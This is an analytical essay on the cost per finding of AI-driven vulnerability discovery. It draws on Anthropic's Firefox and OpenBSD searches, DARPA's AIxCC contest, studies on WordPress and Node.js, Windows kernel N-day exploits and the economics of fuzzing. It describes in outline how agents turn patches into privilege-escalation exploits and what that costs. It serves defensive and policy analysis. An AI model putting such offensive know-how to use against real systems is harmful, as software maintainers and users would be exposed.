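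The assumed checking time is more doubtful. Mozilla reports that the bugs came with small test cases, which let its engineers verify them quickly. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the first bug, and by the time they had submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each report, so Mozilla did more of the checking from then on. A cost per finding based only on Anthropic's spending would have fallen, although part of the work had simply moved to Mozilla.

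Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs the model reported were real. The 90 that were not counted as vulnerabilities were crashes and logic errors that did not threaten security, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Cost per vulnerability should therefore be calculated from the other 22, but treating the 90 as false positives would wrongly give a false-positive rate of 80 percent.

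### What did $152 buy in DARPA's contest?

The widest gap between published and recalculated costs comes from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest in *SoK*, using the organisers' database. In the final, held in the summer of 2025, seven teams' automated systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. They searched copies of real open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted, and could also score by finding real flaws already there.

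DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 "per competition task" and compares this with bug bounties that range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A reader would naturally take a task to be a program to search or a flaw to find. The maintainer of the download tool curl uses the word that way in daniel.haxx.se's *AIxCC curl details* (2025), where he calls each challenge a "task", following the contest's own website.

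But Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides from the prize ceremony, gives the $152 as the cost per "task success", not per challenge. The slides list four kinds of success: a proof of concept, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report supplied by the organisers, and a "bundle" linking the pieces that belong to one flaw. A single flaw could therefore produce four successes for one team and 28 for all seven. Teams could also score where there was no flaw, by recognising that a supplied bug report was wrong, as five of the 13 were.

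According to the same slides, total spending on models and computing was $359,000. The teams found 54 planted flaws and, by DARPA's count, 18 real ones. That works out to about $5,000 per flaw, 33 times the advertised figure.

Even the $152 figure is hard to reconstruct. Dividing $359,000 by $152 implies about 2,360 successes, a number that appears in neither the slides nor DARPA's announcement. Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and their accuracy rates imply that about 430 were correct. By that count, a success cost roughly $830. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that DARPA counted duplicates or that it divided only the $82,000 spent on models, which would imply about 540 successes.

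#### Why were there 70 planted flaws, and then 63?

DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63 after a further review without explaining the difference. An interview published by DARPA still uses 70. Five of the final's 53 challenges lacked a harness, the small test program that passes inputs to the code being searched, and did not count towards the score. Zhang and colleagues leave those five out and find 63 planted flaws in the other 48. The missing seven may have been in the five unscored challenges, though neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues confirm this.

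The correction raised the share of planted flaws found from 77 to 86 percent, although the systems had found the same 54 flaws. The cost per finding stayed the same, because it depends only on the flaws found. This is an advantage in real software, where nobody knows how many flaws remain.

Sources also disagree on the number of real flaws. Zhang and colleagues count 25 instead of 18. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that specialists later reproduced 27. Some of these were not security problems, because the affected project does not promise protection against that kind of crash. Maintainers had already fixed others, and a public fuzzing service had already found one. Counting 27 real flaws instead of 18 lowers the average cost per flaw in the contest from about $5,000 to $4,400.

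#### Seven teams, one set of flaws

The $5,000 figure overstates what a single buyer would have paid, because seven teams searched the same code and several often paid to find the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues publish each team's spending and accuracy, so each team's cost per flaw can be calculated. The table leaves out Lacrosse, which proved only one flaw. The table's last column comes from Trail of Bits (2025), the company that finished second.

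| Team | Total spending | Flaws proved | Cost per flaw | Cost per contest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | $31,800 | 34 | $935 | $151 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 41 | $971 | $379 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 28 | $1,414 | $181 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | 28 | $2,064 | $425 |
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 43 | $2,402 | $263 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 28 | $2,693 | $490 |

These costs per flaw still somewhat overstate the cost of discovery, since the teams spent part of the money on patches. The scoring distorts the cost per point, because a patch earned up to six points and a proof only two. An error in 42-b3yond-6ug's software kept the team from submitting most of its patches, so it paid far more per point than Team Atlanta, the contest winner, even though it paid far less per flaw. For someone worried about attackers, the cost per flaw is more relevant.

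Neither column includes the $2 million that each finalist received to develop its system over the preceding year. Adding that money, $14 million in total, raises the cost to about $200,000 per flaw. But the teams can use their systems again, so only part of the development cost should be charged to this contest. Woeste reports that Fuzzing Brain's system has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 other projects, and that maintainers have confirmed 43 of those vulnerabilities. The finalists' systems are also free to download, and someone who copies one pays only to run it. An estimate of the risk from imitators should therefore leave out the development cost, which matters only when estimating what it takes to be first.

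The organisers also did some of the work by supplying the harnesses and, in 32 of the 48 scored challenges, limiting the search to flaws introduced or exposed by a recent code change. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through the harness. A computer can check for such a crash at almost no cost. In an ordinary search, someone has to build the harness, nobody points to the right part of the code, and many serious flaws never cause a crash.

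After the final, the US government also paid the teams to find flaws in widely used software. Cybersecurity Dive reports prizes of $830,000 for 83 vulnerabilities. The government therefore paid $10,000 per vulnerability, but this figure doesn't measure what the teams spent on searching.

### How raw counts make a search look cheap

Lacrosse, which finished last in the contest, had spent about $7,800 and generated more than 1,200 proofs for the same flaw when its system ran out of resources and crashed. If every proof counted as a finding, Lacrosse would have had by far the lowest cost per finding of any team, at most $6.50. It had the highest cost if only distinct flaws counted, about $7,800 for the one it found.

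Removing duplicates isn't always straightforward. In one contest program, shadowsocks-libev, the organisers planted the same error on five different lines of one function and counted five vulnerabilities. Some teams' software treated the resulting crashes as one flaw, and some patches fixed all five together. Counting by line gives five findings and counting by fix gives one, a fivefold difference in cost per finding. Either rule could be sensible if the evaluator applies it consistently.

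False positives reduce the apparent cost in the same way. Theori submitted 55 proofs, not counting duplicates, but only 34 were valid. Dividing its spending by all 55 would give $578 per finding instead of $935. The contest penalised inaccuracy only mildly, because DARPA's organisers wanted to leave room for experiments. If a share *r* of a team's submissions were accurate, it kept 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴ of its points for a challenge, so a team that was wrong half the time lost only about 6 percent. A maintainer who has to read the reports would be much less forgiving of false ones.

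Some real findings are trivial. The curl maintainer described the flaws planted in his program as rather straightforward, and three of them were nearly the same mistake in three invented protocols. He suspected it was harder to pick them out from all the other possible problems that bug-finding tools report. One commercial tool had recently reported more than 600 potential issues in curl, and only some of them were correct.

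Cost per finding is even harder to interpret when most of the findings from a very large search are unchecked. A critical brief by flyingpenguin (2026) on Anthropic's open-source programme lists 23,019 findings by the model, of which people had checked 1,752, and 75 fixes. About 1,590 of the checked findings (90.6 percent) were confirmed as real. For every million dollars the search may have cost, that is $43 per finding, $630 per confirmed finding and $13,300 per fix. The $43 is too low if many of the unchecked findings are false. Many more fixes came later, so the $13,300 is too high. A report that gives a cost per fix should therefore give the dates of both the search and the count.

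Counting only serious findings keeps minor bugs from lowering the cost per finding. Anthropic reports that the internet company Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Whatever the total bill was, the cost per serious bug was therefore five times the cost per bug overall. Rating severity need not add much to the cost. Carlini and colleagues had experts review 198 of the model's reports, and the experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases. That agreement may not extend to other kinds of software or to weaker models.

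Severity is still only an estimate of what an attacker could do, and age is a worse guide. Reports on AI discoveries often stress how old a flaw is, as with the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Pesoli and colleagues object that a flaw's age doesn't show whether attackers can reach it or use it. Someone may also have found an old flaw years ago and kept it secret.

### What should a campaign publish?

Pesoli and colleagues propose 16 items that every AI search for vulnerabilities should report. Some cover how many findings remain at each stage, from raw candidates to distinct candidates, submitted reports and accepted vulnerabilities, along with their severity and whether an attacker could exploit them. Others cover the spending, including failed runs, the hours people spent on checking, and the work of building the scaffold. Another item is the time until the first useful finding.

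None of the three campaigns comes close to reporting all of this:

| Item | OpenBSD | Firefox | AIxCC final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on models and computing | Under $20,000 | Not published | $359,000 |
| Reports submitted | Not published | 112 | 590 submissions of all kinds, without duplicates |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | "Several dozen" findings, status unclear | 22 | 54 planted, 18 to 27 real |
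| Severity | Only the worst flaw described | 14 of 22 high | Flaws listed by type |
| Hours of human checking | Not published | Not published | Mostly automatic during the contest |
| Development of the scaffold | Reused from earlier searches, cost not published | Not published | $2 million in funding per team |

In the first two columns, the OpenBSD account has a cost but no clear count, and the Firefox account has a clear count but no cost. An evaluator could fill most of the gaps without revealing anything dangerous, because totals for a whole campaign don't expose individual flaws. The most urgent figures to report are total spending with failed runs included, the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities at each severity level, and the hours of checking by everyone involved, including the maintainers. Readers could then calculate the cost per validated finding using their own hourly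 rates.

The evaluator should also set the counting rules before the search begins, so that nobody can choose them afterward to get a preferred figure. A company that sells a security tool benefits from a low cost per finding, while a developer that has promised stricter safeguards once the cost falls below a threshold benefits from a high one. Using the same OpenBSD campaign, the company could report $50 and the developer $20,000.

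## What have AI systems spent per vulnerability so far?

Published costs range from under a dollar to more than $2,000 per result. The table lists what each search cost in model use, excluding anyone's pay.

| Date (2026) | Model | Target | Result | Spent | Number | Cost each | Covers failed runs? | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5-mini | New Node.js packages | Confirmed flaws with proofs | About $23 (estimate) | 36 | $0.64 | Yes | Checking 84 proofs, hours not given |
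| October | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Ten open-source programs with known flaws | Crashes | $8.58 | 10 | $0.86 | Yes (none failed) | Not given |
| May | Not named | WordPress plugins | Confirmed zero-days | About $6,000 (calculated) | Over 300 | About $20 | Apparently | 30 to 60 minutes each |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | WordPress core | Exploit chain | About $25 | 1 | $25 | Unclear | Steering and checking, hours not given |
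| Spring | Claude, version not given | oauth2-proxy, login software | Zero-days | About $200 | 2 | $100 | Within one session | One to two days |
| June | Claude Mythos Preview | Windows kernel, starting from patches | Crashes | $2,200 | 18 | $122 | Unclear | Not given |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | FFmpeg | Vulnerabilities | About $10,000 | No total given | Unknown | Yes | Not given |
| June | Claude Mythos Preview | Windows kernel, starting from patches | Exploits | $15,700 | 8 | $1,960 | Unclear | Not given |
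| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Crude exploits | About $4,000 | 2 | $2,000 | Yes | Not given |
| April | Mostly Claude Opus 4.6 | Outdated copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine | Exploit | $2,283 | 1 | $2,283 | Within one project | About 20 hours |

The OpenBSD search, at no more than $833 per finding, would fall in the middle of this range. Most of the spread comes from how carefully others had already searched the code, whether the tester wanted a flaw or a working exploit, and how much information the model was given at the start.

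### Cents and dollars in little-checked code

The lowest costs are for finding flaws in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its users share millions of these packages, most of them small. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (Ni, Christodorescu and Jia, 2026) describes a scaffold called LLMVD.js that looks for four common kinds of flaw. One agent lists suspicious places in a package, and a second discards those an outsider could not reach. A third works out what an attack would require, and a fourth writes a proof of concept and runs it. A program then checks for a visible effect, such as the contents of a planted file appearing in the output. The agents used GPT-5-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI.

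LLMVD.js produced valid proofs for 433 of 517 packages with known flaws, or 84 percent. The average cost was 8.9 cents per package. Ni and colleagues also report a cost of 5.0 cents per valid proof, which is lower because one package can yield several proofs. Dividing 8.9 cents by the 84 percent success rate gives about 11 cents for each package with at least one valid proof.

Every package in that test had a flaw to find. A more realistic test used 260 packages published in December 2025 that a simple text search had flagged for risky-looking code. LLMVD.js produced apparently working proofs for 84 of them, and the researchers confirmed 36 by inspection. At 8.9 cents a package, the search would have cost about $23, or 64 cents per confirmed flaw. The true figure is probably higher, because the new packages tended to contain more code and cost rises with size. The cost per flaw also varies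 by type. Flaws that let an attacker run system commands turned up in 17 of 65 packages, for about 26 cents each at the average price for that type. The rarest type turned up once in 65 packages, for almost $9.

Checking the model's proofs costs far more than running the model. If each of the 84 proofs took half an hour to inspect at $150 an hour, inspection would cost $6,300, or $175 per confirmed flaw. Many of the rejected proofs worked only because the model had replaced part of the surrounding system or called internal code that outsiders can't use. The researchers rejected all such proofs and think they may have discarded some real vulnerabilities.

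Vulnerabilities in WordPress plugins, small add-ons for the most widely used website software, cost more to find but are still cheap. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security built a search system in three days and ran it for 72 hours. They found more than 300 critical zero-days and confirmed every one by hand. Steven Yu of TrendAI put the average at about $20 per vulnerability.

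The $20 figure is hard to reconcile with the 222 million tokens the system recorded. Three hundred flaws at $20 each come to $6,000, or $27 per million tokens. Even output tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 cost only $25 per million, and agents mostly use input tokens, which are cheaper. At Opus's input price of $5 per million, the tokens would have cost about $1,100, or less than $4 per flaw. Either the $20 includes costs other than the model, or the token count omits part of the search.

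Yu's team needed 30 to 60 minutes to check each flaw. At $150 an hour, that adds $75 to $150, for a total of roughly $95 to $170 per validated finding. The checking comes to 150 to 300 hours of work after three days of scanning, and Yu calls it the main bottleneck. The system had already tested each report against a running copy of the plugin, which removed more than 80 percent of the false positives. Such tests still let some false reports through. Bajaj and colleagues' agents produced more than 200 reports on about 25 web applications, each with a proof that the agents had run. Another round of automatic sorting left half of the reports for people to read, and many of those were still wrong, for example because the flaw existed only in the test setup.

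Yu warned that $20 isn't enough to find a flaw in any given WordPress site. There are more than a million plugins, many maintained by one volunteer with no security budget, so researchers who can choose their targets will find easy ones. His agents also got stuck wherever an exploit needed a paid account key or a code sent to a phone, so the average leaves out flaws behind such barriers.

WordPress's core code gets much more scrutiny than the plugins, yet one discovery there cost about the same. In July 2026, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find an exploit chain that lets an outsider take control of a site without logging in. *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the discovery took about $25 of computing and ten hours, and describes the flaw as the first of its kind in the core for almost a decade.

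Like the $50 for the OpenBSD flaw, the $25 covers only a search that worked. Searchlight Cyber doesn't mention how many other searches failed. If one in twenty succeeds, the expected cost per flaw is $500. The $25 also excludes the time of the researcher, Adam Kues, who chose where to look, steered the model and checked its results. At $150 an hour, ten minutes of his time would cost as much as the computing. Searchlight sells early warnings about such flaws, so a cheap and alarming discovery is good advertising for it. Still, a hundred such searches would cost only $2,500 in computing, which is very little for a way into software that runs a third of the web.

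### What do heavily searched programs cost?

Carlini and colleagues spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs of Mythos Preview against FFmpeg. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that was 16 years old, but did not say how many they found in total. The cost per vulnerability would be $1,000 if they found ten and $200 if they found fifty. Each run cost roughly $20 to $50, so a vulnerability would cost more than a single run mainly because finding one took many runs.

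Firefox is another hard target, and the only cost figure for its largest AI search is a guess. Hacktron's *why mythos doesnt matter for us* estimates that the 271 vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found there took at least $100,000 worth of tokens, or about $370 each. Hacktron, which sells automated code scanning, calls the figure speculation. It also has a reason to make large models look expensive, since it argues that small ones are better value.

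### From a patch to an exploit

With N-days, the patch already shows the model where the flaw is. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could exploit 21 vulnerabilities in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the model received a readable reconstruction of the old code, along with the program files from before and after each patch, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's public notice. It could test its work on a machine that ran the vulnerable version and crashed immediately on any memory error.

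Each model had three trials per vulnerability. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 18 of the 21 vulnerabilities, costing about $2,200 in total, or $122 each. It also built exploits for eight, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. The exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $1,960 each, sixteen times as much as a crash. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the system for 15 vulnerabilities but never completed an exploit. A study that measured only the cost of crashes would have found the two models fairly close.

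Xiao and colleagues don't specify whether the $15,700 covers all 63 trials. If it does, each trial cost about $250 on average. If it covers only one successful trial per exploit, and the other trials cost as much, all the trials together cost about $124,000, or $15,500 per exploit. The first reading seems more natural because the paper presents the sum as the cost of the test's whole output. Still, the two readings differ eightfold, which is a large uncertainty for a figure that people may use to judge risk.

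All 21 flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker would also have to pay to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, as the researchers acknowledge. They nevertheless write that a lone operator could turn a month's patches into exploits with "no specialized expertise". But experts had prepared the files, the test machine and the automatic checks, which weakens that claim. Anthropic had also limited access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and a wide gap between it and other models supports that decision.

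The same researchers tested 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages, but published no costs in dollars. Mythos Preview crashed the engine for 14 of them and built eight exploits, while Opus 4.8 built two. Each trial had a limit of three million tokens, so an exploit took at most about 40 million tokens, including failed trials. In a further test with 50 trials per patch, Mythos produced a crash every time for seven of the 18 flaws, so an attacker could budget for a single run on each of those seven. Opus 4.8 produced a crash every time for only one flaw.

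Exploits for browser engines had cost about as much with older models. Anthropic spent around $4,000 in total on the two Firefox exploits that Opus 4.6 produced. Both were crude and worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox. Because there were only two successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the cost per exploit is wide, from about $550 to $16,500.

Hacktron used the same model against Chrome's JavaScript engine. *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the target was the copy of Chrome built into the chat program Discord, which was nine major versions out of date. The exploit relied on a known flaw, and Discord's main window had no sandbox. An attacker would still have needed another flaw, in Discord's website, to deliver the exploit. The project used 2.3 billion tokens over a week, at about $1 per million.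 That is far below the list price, probably because the model kept rereading the same text and suppliers charge less for that.

The model also needed about 20 hours of help from Hacktron's technical chief, Mohan Pedhapati, who got it out of dead ends. Paganini gives a total cost of $6,283 but doesn't explain the additional $4,000, which would match 20 hours of work at $200 an hour. All three exploit projects cost roughly $2,000 per exploit in model use, but the similarity is partly coincidental. The Windows exploits needed no human help once the trials had started, while the Chrome exploit needed those 20 hours from an expert.

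Bajaj and colleagues similarly depended on expert help in their work on the Linux kernel. An agent spent two days failing to get past one of the kernel's protections, until a human expert found a way around it. The agent then completed most of the remaining steps with some further advice. They don't report the project's cost, but two days of failed runs can cost less than a few hours of work by one of the rare experts able to help.

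### Can small models find the same flaws for less?

Restricting the best models does little to keep costs high if cheap models can do the same work. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, April 2026) argues that small models can do much of it. Fort concludes that the system a model runs in matters more than the model. His company, AISLE, sells such a system, which finds and fixes vulnerabilities and works with many models.

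Fort gave eight cheaper models the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. All eight recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers, including the smallest model, which cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, explained it completely. That model failed a much easier exercise, which was to recognise that some suspicious-looking code was safe. Fort concludes that no single model is best at every security task.

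The main objection is that Fort had already done the searching. One commenter in the reader discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares finding a needle in a haystack with telling a needle from a single straw. Fort says he isolated the code first, as he thinks a good scaffold would. But his question about OpenBSD also pointed the models to the kind of arithmetic that causes the flaw.

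A second objection is that the models raise false alarms. Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. They reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. At $0.11 per million tokens, reading a program with 10,000 functions of 2,000 tokens each would cost $2.20. If the model wrongly flagged two thirds of the functions, checking those reports at half an hour each would cost about $500,000. Repaired code looks more suspicious than most code, so the real false alarm rate should be much lower, but even at 1 percent, checking would cost $7,500.

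Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, tried to find the same two flaws without the hints. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw in any trial, and most attempts still failed when Semgrep named the exact function. Fort's results therefore depended on the explanations and hints as well as the choice of code.

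AISLE answered part of the criticism with a simple scanner that goes through a whole codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with very small models, along with new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. It reports only unconfirmed candidates for OpenBSD. The evidence so far supports using small models to find fairly plain flaws, provided the scaffold supplies the right context, but the evidence for using them to find subtle flaws is thin. AISLE compares only the cost per token, not the cost of a complete scan.

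Hacktron's comparison is more useful because it gives the cost of each scan. One of its researchers had found two zero-days in oauth2-proxy, a program that controls who may log in to a website, by guiding Claude through a search. This took about $200 in tokens and one to two days of work. At $150 an hour, the full cost was between $700 and $1,300 per flaw. Hacktron then ran its automatic system on the same program with eight models and counted how often each reported the two flaws. The last two columns divide the average cost of a scan by the share of scans that found the flaw:

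| Model | Cost per scan | Found flaw A | Found flaw B | Reports per scan | Expected cost, A | Expected cost, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $3.70 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 264 | $4 | $4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 490 | $14 | $17 |
| GPT-5.4 | $12 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 30 | $17 | $30 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $2.80 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 78 | $28 | $9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $7.30 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 180 | At least $24 | $24 |
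| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $55 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 390 | $73 | $73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $79 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 260 | $79 | $111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $122 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1,120 | $146 | $366 |

On these figures, running a small model several times is usually better value than running a large one once. Opus 4.6 found flaw A every time, but if scans are independent, two with GPT-5.4 mini would have about a 91 percent chance of finding it for $20, a quarter of the price. Hacktron noticed, however, that only the successful scans for flaw A had received a clear description of how people install the program. Repeating a scan with the same poor description might fail every time, whatever the model.

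Hacktron left the cost of checking reports out of this test, and the ranking changes once a person has to check them. Flash Lite produces an average of 293 reports for each time it finds flaw A, while GPT-5.4 produces 43. Flash Lite saves $13 on scanning but adds 250 reports, so GPT-5.4 is cheaper if checking a report costs more than about 5 cents. For flaw B, the break-even point is about 14 cents. An automatic check might cost that little, but a person's time would cost more. These thresholds are rough because some of the additional reports may describe other real flaws, and repeated scans will produce many duplicates.

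The test also covers just two flaws in one program, both discovered with a large model's help. Hacktron admits that it may have unintentionally tuned its instructions to Flash Lite, because it used small models during development. It recommends large models for checking complex reports and for programs as complicated as browsers. The Windows results support this advice, since even Opus 4.8 could not build an exploit there. So far, the evidence that small models lower the cost of candidate reports is much stronger than the evidence that they lower the cost of exploits.

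### Where the tokens go

Even with the same model, the scaffold can change the cost more than tenfold. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, gave four agents ten tasks from CyberGym, the benchmark of real open-source programs. Each agent received the code and the point where input enters the program, but no description of the flaw. It had two hours to produce an input that crashed the program, and any crash counted. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

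| Agent | Model | Total cost of ten tasks | Success rate | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $8.58 | 100% | $0.86 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | $21.43 | 80% | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $21.06 | 50% | $4.21 |
| Cybench's agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $49.34 | 50% | $9.87 |

OpenCode cost less than a tenth as much per success as Cybench's agent. Lu and Chen suspect that the two weaker scaffolds dropped old parts of the record when it grew too long, so the model had to read and work out the same things again. They ran each combination only once, so the exact ratios could change if the runs were repeated.

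They then sorted the activity in 200 runs, including runs with four add-ons meant to save money. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43 percent of the tokens, and reasoning about a possible flaw and how to trigger it took another 17 percent. By the researchers' weighting, however, reasoning about the flaw accounted for 40 percent of the failures and understanding the code for 28 percent. Writing the final input was rarely the problem. In 38 of the 67 failed runs, the agent never saw the result of a test, so those runs cost money without producing a candidate that the agent had checked.

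The add-ons meant to save money often failed to do so. The agent succeeded both with and without the add-on, and spent less with it, in only 24 percent of the comparisons. One method, which shortens the record of earlier steps, cut Codex's total cost by 26 percent with the same success rate. But the cost rose by 10 percent on the seven tasks that Codex solved both ways, so the saving came from the other three tasks. The method still lowers the expected cost per success.

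Additional tools can also cost more than they save. Ni and colleagues compared LLMVD.js with an earlier system that combines a model with conventional program analysis. The earlier system cost 9.7 cents per package and succeeded on 253 of 299, even though it had the advantage of starting from a written report of the flaw. LLMVD.js cost 8.5 cents per package and succeeded on 268.

Lu and Chen built a tool to reduce rereading. It links the code that receives input to the conditions that would make an operation unsafe, and saves those links for later steps. On 20 tasks, it cut the total cost by 18 percent for Codex and 24 percent for OpenCode without reducing the success rate. The savings are useful but much smaller than the cost difference between a good scaffold and a poor one.

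## How does AI compare with the computing cost of fuzzing?

Fuzzers found vulnerabilities on rented computers long before AI agents did, so they are a natural benchmark for the cost of AI search. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the results of fuzzing grow with spending by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They concluded that finding the same bugs faster is cheap, but that each new bug costs far more than the last.

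### Twice the machines for one more bug

Böhme and Falk recorded when each fuzzer found a bug or reached a new part of a program, then divided those times by two, four, eight and so on to estimate what more machines would have achieved. The method therefore assumes that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. More informatively, each doubling of machines added about the same number of new bugs, a pattern that explained at least 97 percent of the variation. If one more bug takes twice as many machines, the next takes four times the original number and the one after that takes eight times.

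Real fleets probably do worse, because the calculation assumes that machines share everything they find instantly and without overhead. Despite the four years of processor time, the evidence on vulnerabilities comes only from 25 programs with known vulnerabilities and a count of crashes in a larger set.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the result with a thought experiment in which Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it finds nothing new for a month. Google then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. Böhme and Falk estimate that an attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month on twice as many machines as Google's 2.5 million has at most about a 15 percent chance of finding another critical bug. With 100 times as many, they estimate the attacker would find at most five.

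The 15 percent figure looks too low. If a hundredfold increase adds five bugs, a doubling should add 5 × log 2 / log 100, or about 0.75 bugs on average, which gives roughly a 53 percent chance of at least one. A 15 percent chance would be about right if a hundredfold increase added only one bug. Even so, an attacker would need millions of machines to find a handful of bugs.

### Why the average hides the rising cost

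Bugs differ enormously in how easily a random input triggers them. If one input in a million triggers a bug, finding it takes a million inputs on average. After *N* inputs, a fuzzer has probably found most of the bugs that a single input has a chance well above 1/*N* of triggering, and almost none of those for which the chance is far below 1/*N*.

If as many bugs have a chance of being found between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on, every doubling of effort uncovers the same number of bugs. Böhme and Falk simulated a spread like this and got curves much like the measured ones. The pattern would not hold if all bugs were equally easy to find, or if only one remained.

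In the following example, the first bug costs $100 and every doubling of total spending finds one more:

| Total spending | Bugs found | Average cost per bug | Cost of the latest bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $400 | 3 | $133 | $200 |
| $1,600 | 5 | $320 | $800 |
| $12,800 | 8 | $1,600 | $6,400 |
| $51,200 | 10 | $5,120 | $25,600 |
| $102,400 | 11 | $9,309 | $51,200 |

By the eleventh bug, the marginal cost (the cost of the latest bug) is more than five times the average, because the average still includes the cheap early bugs. Published costs per finding for AI campaigns are also averages, so they are a poor guide to what the next finding would cost.

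### When should a defender stop?

A software company that looks only at costs should compare the cost of finding one more bug with the loss that finding it would prevent. Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, from 2014, turns this into a stopping rule. Let *T* be the cost of dealing with a vulnerability that outsiders find, *q* the chance that they find or exploit it, and *Y* the cost of handling a bug that the company finds itself. The company should keep fuzzing until it has spent more than *q* × *T* − *Y* since it last found a potentially exploitable bug.

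Suppose *T* is $100,000, *q* is 10 percent and *Y* is $2,000, which gives a limit of $8,000. In the example above, the company should stop after eight bugs, because the ninth would cost $12,800. If it compared the limit with the average cost per bug instead, it would continue to the tenth. Finding the last two bugs would cost $38,400 and save the company only $16,000.

Attackers can use the same rule with their expected gain in place of the company's loss. An intelligence agency that values each new vulnerability at $1 million would keep searching until it had found 15. Microsoft Research concludes that well-funded attackers who don't need to make a profit will search beyond the point where a cost-conscious company stops.

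The rule also shows why average cost can be a misleading indicator. Suppose the cost of search falls by 90 percent, so the first bug costs $10. With the same limit of $8,000 for each additional bug, the company stops after 11 bugs instead of eight. It has spent $10,240, or $931 per bug, compared with $1,600 before. The average has fallen by only 42 percent because the company has gone on to harder bugs. Böhme and Falk recommend comparing fuzzers by how long they take to find the same bugs. The same approach would suit AI models.

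### What does fuzzing cost in dollars?

Google publishes enough about OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, for a rough estimate of its computing cost. Google's *ClusterFuzz*, a page about the underlying software, says the service runs on 100,000 virtual machines (rented shares of physical computers). By February 2023, the service had helped find and fix 8,900 vulnerabilities. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* puts the total at over 13,000 by May 2025, an increase of about 4,100 in 27 months.

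Google doesn't publish the cost, so the estimate needs several assumptions:

- All 100,000 machines ran without a break for the 27 months.
- Each machine had one processor core.
- Each cost one cent an hour, a guess at the discounted price of machines that the cloud provider can take back at any time.

At one cent per hour, the total is about $20 million, or $4,800 per vulnerability. The cost rises in proportion to the hourly price, so at five cents per hour it would be $24,000 per vulnerability. Counting all 22,000 bugs fixed in that period, security-related or not, gives about $900 per bug at one cent per hour.

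It is hard to tell whether this cost has risen. *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reports 264 potential vulnerabilities in the service's first five months, when it was processing 10 trillion inputs a day. If one core handles between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs a second, each potential vulnerability cost between $1,600 and $15,800. OSS-Fuzz has since grown from 47 projects to 1,000, and the projects keep changing. The new code can keep the marginal cost down even if the cost of finding another bug in any one unchanged program keeps doubling.

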